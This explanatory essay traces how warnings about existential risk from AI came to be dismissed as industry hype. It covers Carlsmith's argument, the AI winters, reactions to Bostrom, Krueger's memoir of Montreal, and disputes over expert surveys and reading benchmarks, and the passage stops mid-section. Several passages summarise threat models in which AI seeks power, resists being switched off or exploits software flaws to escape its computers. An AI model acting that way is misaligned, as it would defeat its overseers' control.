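# How concern about AI safety came to be taken for AI hype

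## What safety researchers claimed and what counts as hype

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, and much of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist today. Some people in the field think such systems could kill everyone or permanently take the future out of human control, a possibility usually called existential risk. Most people who take this risk seriously also expect AI to become very powerful soon. The companies that build AI predict the same thing, and they have products and shares to sell. Many academics, critics and journalists therefore came to see the warnings as part of the sales pitch, and so as AI hype. Hype here means claims about what AI can or will do that go beyond the evidence.

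The dispute mixes up three questions: whether AI is advancing fast, whether that is dangerous, and who gains from saying so. Answering one does not settle the others, so knowing whether a forecaster stands to profit does not show whether the forecast is true.

### The capability claim and the danger claim

The capability claim is that AI will soon be very powerful. The danger claim is that this power may escape human control, or that people may misuse it. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses the case for existential risk as an argument with two corresponding premises. The first is that AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful. The second is that if they do become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Because the second premise is conditional, someone can accept it and still doubt that AI will become extremely powerful.

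Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, spelled the argument out at greater length for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In his version, by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would let them do.
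2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in very damaging ways, costing more than $1 trillion, say.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

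Only the first line is a capability claim. Each line assumes the ones above it, so the probabilities multiply. In the short form:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

Someone who thinks powerful AI has only a 2% chance of arriving by 2070 cannot put the chance of this kind of catastrophe above 2%. Expecting powerful AI by then does not require expecting catastrophe, though. Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% in May 2022, so he still considered it unlikely.

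The confusion with hype begins with the claim that powerful AI is coming. A sceptic who thinks powerful AI is a fantasy can dismiss the danger without examining the argument for it. A safety researcher who wants people to examine that argument must first persuade them that powerful AI is coming, which AI companies' sales staff are also trying to do.

Claims that AI is dangerous assume different levels of capability, depending on the danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes accidents and misuse, such as AI helping someone create a lethal pathogen, from AI "going rogue". The pathogen scenario needs only a system that is very good at biology, while the rogue scenario typically assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, or even superintelligence, which would surpass human thinking. *A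 Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also lists high capability among the "preconditions" of disaster, separately from misaligned goals.

The argument depends on AI becoming powerful, but not on this happening soon. Carlsmith notes that his main points don't depend on any particular date. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener was already worrying in 1960 about whether "the purpose put into the machine" would match what people want. But the expectation that powerful AI will arrive soon makes the matter urgent, and safety researchers share that expectation with the industry. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) find it surprising that some of the industry's strongest critics share the view of many AI chief executives that superintelligence will overcome every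 practical obstacle. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, goes further and treats the inevitability of superintelligence and the promise that only its makers can keep people safe as a single story told by tech "prophets". Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads a promoter's inflated claims.

### Four positions

People can accept either claim without the other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation, accepts both. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and that they expect building superintelligence with present methods to result in human extinction.

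It is also common to expect fast progress without catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject both utopian and dystopian pictures. By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Bommasani, expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, but thought that people and organisations would change more slowly and so set the pace of change.

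Thais (2024), a researcher at Columbia University's Data Science Institute, is one of the doubters. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, she points out that nobody has proved that scaling, the training of ever larger models on more data, is the right way to reach general AI, though she still wants strict rules. She cites Robert Atkinson among those who think general AI is far off. The title of his 2016 report calls "It's Going to Kill Us!" a myth.

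| | Fears grave harm | Does not expect grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects fast progress** | Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI: superintelligence may come within years and would probably kill everyone | Kapoor and colleagues: capabilities will rise quickly, and resilient institutions can manage the risks |
| **Doubts fast progress** | Thais: AI that works worse than its sellers claim already hurts people, so regulate it | Robert Atkinson: AGI is far off and the talk of extinction is a myth |

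The "grave harm" column includes both MIRI's fear of AI that works too well and Thais's fear of AI that doesn't work. One of her examples is a hospital tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, which missed most cases and raised many false alarms. She calls for independent audits that don't rely on the developer's word, mandatory transparency, and enforcement of existing fraud, product liability and consumer protection law. She wants these measures because she doesn't believe the industry's promises, so people who call AI overhyped don't necessarily want it left alone.

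The bottom row has become harder to defend since she wrote. Williams (2026), himself a sceptic of imminent superintelligence, reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024, and that a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis. The sceptics he respects accept the direction of change but dispute the speed and scale of what comes next.

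### What counts as hype

The following three definitions of hype cover different things, but none requires the speaker to be dishonest. Placani, quoted in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), calls it "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines it as overpromising about the future that attracts investment, often ends in disappointment, and always benefits some people at the expense of others. For Thais, hype is any claim about what AI can do, or any description of a system, that lacks support from experiment or rigorous theory.

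That separates hype from three things people often confuse with it. An error is a false belief, and it can overestimate or underestimate AI. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. They underestimated AI, but nobody would call that hype. A speaker lies only if he disbelieves what he says. Some hype is lying. Thais, for example, cites the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on an image-recognition test to get better numbers for its marketing.

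Sincere overconfidence is harder for outsiders to spot. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, described his own at a 1984 panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Ten years earlier, a colleague had told him he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he thought he could do all the things he had promised in ten years, but he told the panel's audience, "I haven't done them."

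A claim is hype if it goes beyond the evidence available when the speaker made it, so a claim can be hype and later come true. Whether the speaker was lying or overconfident is a separate question about their state of mind. In 2015 Elon Musk called self-driving almost a solved problem. In 2024 Thais still did not expect safe and reliable autonomous vehicles soon. By late 2026 Kapoor and colleagues could mention in passing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Musk's claim was still hype, because it went beyond what anyone could show in 2015.

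Taken literally, though, Thais's definition makes every prediction of AGI hype, even a careful one, along with every warning that depends on such a prediction. By experimental support she means reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment, and by theoretical support she means derivation from statistics or mathematics. No forecast about systems that don't exist yet can have either. It seems fairer to ask whether past trends and the forecaster's record justify the confidence of the forecast.

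### Hype inside the research community

Thais starts with the laboratories in explaining hype, while many other accounts blame marketing departments and the press. Researchers test systems under tidier conditions than those in which companies deploy them. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models, often measure less than their names suggest. For example, Google's language model BERT did well on a test of argument comprehension by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions. Researchers also leave out uncertainty and use grand language. The paper announcing the game-playing program AlphaZero described it as "superhuman" and as working "without human knowledge", although people who understood the game had built it.

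Private investment in AI was about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times higher than in 2013. Investors who want quick returns also reward researchers for exaggerating the speed and novelty of their work. Journalists who lack the training to check these claims repeat them, the public comes to expect the results, and those expectations in turn influence what funders pay for.

AI safety comes in at the end of this chain. Thais argues that talk of AGI being close has brought "massive amounts of funding" to companies working on AI safety, while groups that deal with the harms of existing systems get relatively little. Her objection depends on there being no good grounds for thinking AGI is close. If it is close, she needs another reason to object to the funding. She doesn't accuse safety researchers of lying or examine whether advanced AI would be dangerous. Her evidence for the chain is a collection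 of cases from other people's studies. These cases are good evidence that each step happens, but they don't show how much of the hype each one produces.

### The AI winters

AI researchers had their own reason to distrust grand predictions, since earlier ones had hurt their field. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to replace people in every function within organisations in much less than 25 years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation". Government funding began drying up soon afterwards, as IEEE Spectrum recounts in *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

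Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. Lighthill (1973) found in the *Lighthill Report* that no part of the field had delivered the major impact its researchers had promised. He singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program must consider grows so quickly with the size of the problem that methods that work on a tabletop of toy blocks fail on anything larger. He also noted that the published predictions had gone further than most researchers themselves expected, and that the failure of these "inflated predictions" had added to the researchers' embarrassment. The British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

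People now call this the first AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse after inflated promises fail. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the label in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM). Membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. The cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, and the Council had commissioned Lighthill's report to justify withdrawing money from one of them, in Edinburgh. Some people did lose their funding in the 1970s because of broken promises, but the field as a whole kept growing.

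Nobody disputes that there was an AI winter in the late 1980s, which Haigh describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). The boom before it was based on expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. The computer maker DEC boasted that two of them saved it more than $40 million a year. DARPA, the US military's research agency, won Congress's support for a large programme by promising military uses, with a self-driving vehicle as a test case. At the 1984 panel where Schank confessed, his Yale colleague Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the vehicles fail to roll, every startup fails, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter".

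He thought it unlikely. DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought expert systems to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain them, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. The slump lasted two decades. Researchers working on neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, called their work by other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

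Careful researchers suffered along with careless ones, which largely explains why researchers can see a grand prediction from another laboratory as a threat to their own grants. Schank had foreseen that company presidents disappointed with their AI groups would complain to the top of the Defense Department. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator applies the same lesson to the current boom in language models, arguing that a bust damages research funding as well as commercial investment.

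Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, was already linking hype and fear in 1984, when he told the panel that exaggerated fears were the "flip side" of exaggerated expectations. He meant fears about privacy, jobs and helplessness, but he called them "not groundless" and thought AI researchers should concern themselves with the human effects of their work, as people expect physicists to do with arms control.

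### One sentence and three listeners

Take the sentence "AI will soon find serious software flaws unaided."

An investor who hears this claim sees a market, because firms pay for security testing and a product that does the work without expensive staff could sell very widely. The word "soon" matters most to the investor because it affects which company to back and when.

A safety researcher treats the claim that an AI system can find software flaws as the first premise of an argument about danger. Such a system can help a criminal exploit a flaw before anyone repairs it, and a system with goals its makers did not intend might use a flaw to escape the computers that hold it. The researcher adds these dangers to a claim that is only about capability, and could be wrong about them even if the claim is true, for instance if defenders make better use of the tool than attackers do.

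A critic of hype would find the sentence mostly loose wording. It is unclear how soon is meant and whose standard of "serious" applies, and the critic would be especially suspicious of "unaided". When Google claimed that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916, Kapoor and Narayanan investigated. They found that the claim was, in Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI #170*, basically press-release puffery with a grain of truth.

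Events have since resolved much of the capability question. Williams reports that in 2026 AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. The number doesn't show whether attackers or defenders will gain more from this. Williams takes the figure from Anthropic, which builds and sells such systems, so the critic still has reason to ask how much help the systems had.

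## How AI researchers received the first warnings, up to 2017

AI researchers first heard warnings about superhuman AI years before any company had a chatbot to sell. The warnings came mostly from philosophers, physicists and the staff of small non-profit institutes, so they did not obviously look like a sales pitch. Researchers complained instead that the warnings sounded like films, shared vocabulary with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prophecies, and were repeated by famous people who had never built an AI system.

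### Science fiction and the singularity

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines would one day be able to make themselves smarter, and that the smarter machines would find further improvements until they far surpassed human intelligence. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Later writers, including Kurzweil, called it the singularity. Kurzweil, who looked forward to it, expected that around 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing as well as a person, and that in the mid-2040s human intelligence would grow by a factor of billions.

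MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute in its early years, worried about the same event. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, cites Kurzweil for the word "singularity" and then says the institute aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. An AI researcher who knew only the institute's name could easily have taken it for a group of Kurzweil's followers.

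The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, took up the subject in 2008. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became prominent critics of the warnings.

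Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. They described a spectrum of popular ideas, from Kurzweil's utopia to novels and films about runaway robots, and the panel doubted both ends. This put people who feared superhuman AI in the same category as people whose books promised it would be wonderful.

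The panel members who studied the question wanted scientists to tell the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely, and to explain why they felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman did not give that explanation, but they did say that AI researchers openly found the pace of their field somewhat disappointing, which made an intelligence explosion look remote. The panel also wanted more research on checking how complex systems might behave, so it saw some value in the subject.

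In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". So researchers were already connecting the warnings with hype in 2009, when nobody was accusing those giving them of working for the industry. Five years later, Selman wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. They now thought progress was speeding up but hadn't agreed on what to do about it.

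### Bostrom's book and the famous names

The public argument began in 2014. On 1 May the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction" could be the worst mistake in history. According to a University of Nottingham blog, the release of the science fiction film *Transcendence* prompted the article.

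That summer Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might destroy them while pursuing a goal they had given it. Bill Gates supplied a quotation for the cover. In October Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Hawking warned that full AI could end the human race.

Russell gave a short version of Bostrom's argument in a reply to critics, which MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) reprints. The objective that designers give a system leaves out some of the things people care about. A system that optimises hard will often push those things to extreme values if doing so helps at all with the objective. Russell compared this with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Any sufficiently capable system will also prefer to keep running and to acquire resources,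 because both help with almost any task. The argument involves no demon or malicious robot, and it doesn't require the machine to be conscious.

Bostrom's timeline for human-level AI was more cautious than that of AI experts. In a 2013 survey, the most cited authors in AI gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of AI that could do most human professions, and 2070 for a 90% chance. Bostrom thought those medians put too little probability on later dates. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of safety research likewise said they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted work to start early because they thought making such systems safe would take several decades.

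Many reviewers missed this. The philosopher John Searle described Bostrom as warning of an "impending apocalypse" and objected that a machine without consciousness cannot have a real motive, and so cannot set out to kill anyone. This objection works against a story about malice but not against Russell's argument, since a system that only behaves as if it had goals can do the same damage.

Edward Moore Geist of Stanford objected that extraordinary claims about AI needed extraordinary evidence, given that researchers had struggled to build machines that showed much intelligence at all. Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the passage. Geist thought Bostrom was solving "a problem that probably does not exist", though he agreed that it was time to take the ethics and policy of AI seriously. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi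 quoted Hawking, Gates and Musk and called true AI "utterly implausible".

Not every reviewer of Bostrom's book was hostile. Brundage (2015) titled his review *Taking superintelligence seriously*, which most AI researchers were declining to do. But the association with fiction lasted. Wilks (2019), an AI researcher himself, was still arguing that science fiction had helped to motivate the book's revival of the idea, though even if he was right, that has no bearing on whether the idea is true.

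### The open letter of January 2015

In early January 2015, about 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico for a closed conference on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, the young non-profit that organised it, then published a mild open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three leading figures in deep learning, the neural-network method behind the recent progress. Korbonits (2015), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, called them "the holy trinity" of deep learning and took their signatures as proof that the letter was not alarmist.

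Newspapers and websites reported the letter as a call to save humanity from machines. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked that coverage under the line "Don't believe the hype about artificial intelligence, or the horror". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, told the magazine she was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing but superintelligence. Selman, who had contributed to the letter, said it was meant partly to calm things down. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and that a few people could look into it.

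Then Musk announced that he was giving the institute $10 million to distribute as grants for research on keeping AI beneficial. The magazine's writer added an update admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. Researchers had signed a sober document about research priorities, and the press was now covering it alongside Musk's fears about the end of civilisation.

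### What the researchers said

In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Rodney Brooks called worrying about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering" and an immense waste of time. Brooks had co-founded the robot maker iRobot and was then running Rethink Robotics. He complained about high-profile people "who are in tech but not AI". He pointed to iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, which finds its way around furniture and circles back over dirty patches but doesn't know that humans exist. He argued that a program that can label a picture of a cat has little idea what a cat is, and that nothing in deep learning gives a machine goals of its own. He thought that, with spectacular luck, people might have AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years.

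Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made a widely remembered comparison, quoted in Higginbotham (2016), *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He had given his reasons a year earlier in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said overpopulation might be a terrible problem on Mars once people had lived there for centuries, but nobody could do anything useful about it now. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work productively on something so far away, and he worried much more about jobs.

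LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, did not doubt that intelligent machines would come. When asked about Kurzweil in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), he called their arrival "clearly a matter of time". But he disliked overselling. In an IEEE Spectrum interview excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he blamed the AI winters on people who had claimed things they could not deliver. He also said that hype comes from people "who are either dishonest or self-deluded" and makes life harder for honest scientists. In 2017, he still thought human-level AI was decades off (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*).

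Bengio, at the University of Montreal, told Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* in 2015 that what worried people in his field was "the fear-mongering that is happening". He feared it might scare off students and investors, in a field that had already lost its funding once over other people's predictions, and that someone who believed in the danger might attack researchers.

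Yoshua Bengio's interview in Knight (2016), *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, shows how warnings about AI came to be confused with hype. Knight asked whether researchers might accidentally "unleash the demon", a phrase he attributed to Musk. Bengio replied that journalists like stories about a genius in a garage, and that companies like to say AI is almost here and they will deliver it. He was answering a question about danger by objecting to exaggerated claims of progress. His answer is fair if danger can come only from a sudden breakthrough, but it doesn't address the concern of someone who expects the breakthrough in fifty years and wants to prepare.

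Brooks cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions of human-level AI as evidence that nobody knows when such AI will come, but he also said it would most likely take centuries. Sotala pointed out that if nobody knows, nobody should be confident of a late date either. MIRI added that even a late date would be little comfort if, say, AI took 200 years to build and safe AI took 250.

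Ng's point about usefulness was the strongest of these. Someone can accept the whole argument for danger and still think that research done decades too early will be wasted, because nobody knows what the dangerous systems will look like. The strength of this objection depended on how much time was left. Bengio said in 2016 that machines were still far from reading a paragraph and reasonably answering any question about it. Language models were able to do this within a decade. In 2015 Selman had said it was much less clear that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, and that fundamental barriers might stop them. AI systems have since become very good at both.

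### Krueger's account of Montreal

David Krueger began a master's degree in Bengio's research group in 2013. He believes he was the second person to enter AI largely because he feared human extinction. His account of those years is one participant's memoir, written more than a decade later, after he had initiated a public statement on extinction risk. It is valuable because it describes what researchers said to one another when no reporters were present.

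Krueger had thought human-level AI was about a century away until late 2012, when he watched Hinton's online course on neural networks and cut his estimate to a couple of decades. He arrived in Montreal expecting that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about it. He found that mostly they hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and that it was hard to predict anything after that. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

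Bostrom's book led AI researchers to address concerns about AI safety reluctantly. As Krueger remembers it, virtually all of them were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation and discussed it only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Bengio said people "read too much science fiction". He went on Radio Canada to play down the concerns and sent the broadcast to his group's mailing list, together with an article about the Future of Life Institute's letter.

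Krueger replied at once that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. He wrote that the institute's research document lacked urgency, probably to win wider support. He quoted its passage on systems that might resist being switched off and pointed out that this problem was still unsolved. He thought political change mattered even more than research, because competing countries and companies would take the immediate gains from powerful AI and accept the long-term risk. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Around the same time, Bengio argued in conversation that whales have bigger brains than humans and are not superintelligent.

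After that, Krueger says, almost everyone he spoke to about the risk openly mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering. He says he had come out as a "doomer", though nobody used the word yet.

Parts of this account can be checked. Bengio made the same complaints about science fiction and fear-mongering in interviews published in 2015 and 2016. Krueger seems to misremember one detail. He recalls the article on the mailing list as criticising the open letter, but the words he quoted from it at the time match the update in Popular Science, whose writer had praised the letter and attacked the journalists. No published record confirms how widespread the mockery was, and a student who argued about extinction at every opportunity would have met more of it than most.

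By about 2016, researchers were responding differently to warnings about AI. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine-learning conference had made the topic more respectable. Bengio, who had once called the concern nonsense, now called it valid but not pressing, with room for a few people to work on it, and his view would later shift much further. Krueger could now tell a stranger at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, and the stranger would say that was cool and name a specialism such as computer vision. If Krueger asked whether they worried about AI killing everyone, they would say not really. He felt that people were treating him like a member of a cult, politely changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

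This indifference may have been harder to argue with than the mockery. Bengio had at least engaged with the argument, in eleven emails. A researcher who sees extinction risk as just another speciality, like computer vision, has no reason to check whether the argument is sound.

### Why Russell's standing did not settle the matter

The complaint that the warnings came from outsiders did not apply to Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook from which much of the field had learned AI. According to Krueger, Russell was already raising the issue at a major AI conference in 2013, before Bostrom's book came out.

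Krueger's explanation is that AI researchers had changed their minds about who counted as an expert. In 2012 a neural network from Hinton's group won the leading image-recognition competition by a wide margin, and the people who had stuck with neural networks became the authorities. They dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the methods from before machine learning took over. Journalists who wanted an expert view went to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, and all three played the danger down. Krueger suspects that, after years as underdogs, they didn't want to spoil their method's success by asking whether it was bad news. That's a guess, and the simpler explanation, that they knew how badly their systems still worked, fits the interviews just as well.

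Russell had written the *Independent* article with Hawking, and MIRI complained that most readers took from such pieces the message "Stephen Hawking thinks AI is scary!" Hawking's fame brought the article more readers, but it also made the article look like a physicist's opinion.

Russell's standing as a textbook author could show that the worry was respectable, but not that it was correct, and equally eminent people disagreed with him. He was still answering them in 2019, in a chapter of his book *Human Compatible* called "The Not-So-Great Debate", which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) picked out as a highlight. An article he drew from the book was titled *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*.

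### One survey and two readings

In March 2016 Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, surveyed experts about superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent his anonymous questionnaire to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, and asked a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

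| Answer | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review that September, with the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He added the last two rows together, which gave 92.5% of the fellows. He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he took their answers to mean that they saw nothing to worry about.

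Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They added together the middle two rows instead, and wrote that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Etzioni had not asked anyone whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell, one of the people in the field best known for worrying about AI, had taken the survey himself and chosen "more than 25 years", which Etzioni had counted as a sign that he was not worried.

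Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom had asked about danger in his survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out on balance bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also argued that people can warn of a long-term risk without calling it imminent, just as they don't ignore climate change just because its worst effects are decades away.

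Nobody disputed the survey's numbers. The disagreement was about whether a danger more than 25 years away deserves attention now, which a question about dates cannot answer. The survey bears only on the capability claim, and only imprecisely, because "more than 25 years" covers both a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who shared Ng's estimate of thousands of years. Only the 20 fellows who said "never" ruled it out. Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's headline did not follow from his data, but 75% of 80 volunteers is also weak evidence for "inevitable".

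Other experts chose their words in the same way. Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, also from 2016, reported that its panel had found no cause for concern that AI is "an imminent threat to humankind", a conclusion Dafoe and Russell could also have accepted.

Etzioni replied in November. He apologised to Bostrom for quoting an anonymous fellow in his article who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and Bostrom accepted the apology. Etzioni agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he stood by his data and said time would tell.

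### Borrowed prestige

Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, has offered an explanation of how people with so little standing in AI came to lead the public discussion of it. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces statements about AI as an existential threat through the press from 2014 to 2018 and then into policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. Galanos calls the speakers "expanding experts", prestigious people who extended their undoubted authority in physics or business to a subject where their knowledge was questionable. Newspapers quoted them and governments took up what the newspapers printed, while AI specialists were largely absent from the discussion.

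This helps explain why the researchers were irritated and why so few of them read the argument behind the headlines. They saw other people describing their work to ministers and voters in terms they thought false, and they expected to suffer for it when the machines disappointed. But Galanos's chronology only covers who was speaking, and someone outside the field, such as a physicist, can repeat a sound argument. Russell also doesn't fit the chronology well, since he was an AI expert and had been involved from the start.

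Galanos also criticised the evidence in a talk from the same year, *AI hype and experts* (Galanos, 2019), which ties the latest wave of hype to Hawking and Musk and calls the data in Bostrom's book suspicious with regard to expertise. The criticism has some merit, because the largest group in Bostrom's expert surveys was 72 people from a conference on AGI, who were keener than the others to respond and typically predicted earlier dates. But the figures that Dafoe and Russell relied on came from the most cited researchers, and Bostrom thought even their dates were too early.

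For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They said that hype might harm their research, because people would expect or fear more than the specialists could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate their promises slightly to get funding.

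## Belief in scaling and the reaction against overclaiming in language research

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that deals with human language, and today's chatbots grew out of it. In 2018, NLP researchers saw newspapers turn a narrow test result into a claim that machines could read better than people. Over the next few years, many researchers got used to answering reports of success with examples of failure. They had good reasons, but the habit made anyone who expected larger models to keep improving look gullible or like a salesman.

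### A reading test in the headlines

In January 2018 the Chinese online retailer Alibaba announced that its AI had beaten people on a Stanford University reading test, scoring 82.44 against a human score of 82.304. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) repeated an Alibaba scientist's statement that machines could now answer objective questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy. CNN reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

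The test, known as SQuAD, has more than 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia. The answer to each one appears word for word in the passage, so a system only has to find the right phrase. Percy Liang, one of the test's creators, explained to James Vincent (2018), in The Verge's *No, machines can't read better than humans*, that to answer when somebody was born, a program spots the word "when" and looks for dates. Liang thought reading tests for elementary schools were harder, because they include questions about why people did things.

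The human score was also a poor guide to how well people read. It came from online workers who earned a few cents per answer and had about 24 seconds for each, according to Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018). Asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker wrote "Edinburgh" and two wrote "Scottish Parliament building". That disagreement lowered the human score, although nobody had misread anything. Stanford had collected the human answers to find badly worded questions like this one.

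Researchers objected at once. The psychologist Gary Marcus, quoted by The Next Web, told his followers to expect "grossly misleading reports". But the people who corrected the headlines also thought the result was impressive. Pranav Rajpurkar, another of the test's creators, said that before SQuAD nobody could have been certain that computers would match people even at this task. The newspapers had exaggerated a real advance, and a reader who learned only that the headlines were wrong would have underestimated it.

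### Finding the trick

In 2017, months before the headlines, Liang and his colleague Robin Jia published a way to fool such systems by adding a distracting sentence to each passage. For a question about the quarterback who was 38 in a particular Super Bowl, they added a sentence about a second quarterback with a different number, and the system answered wrongly.

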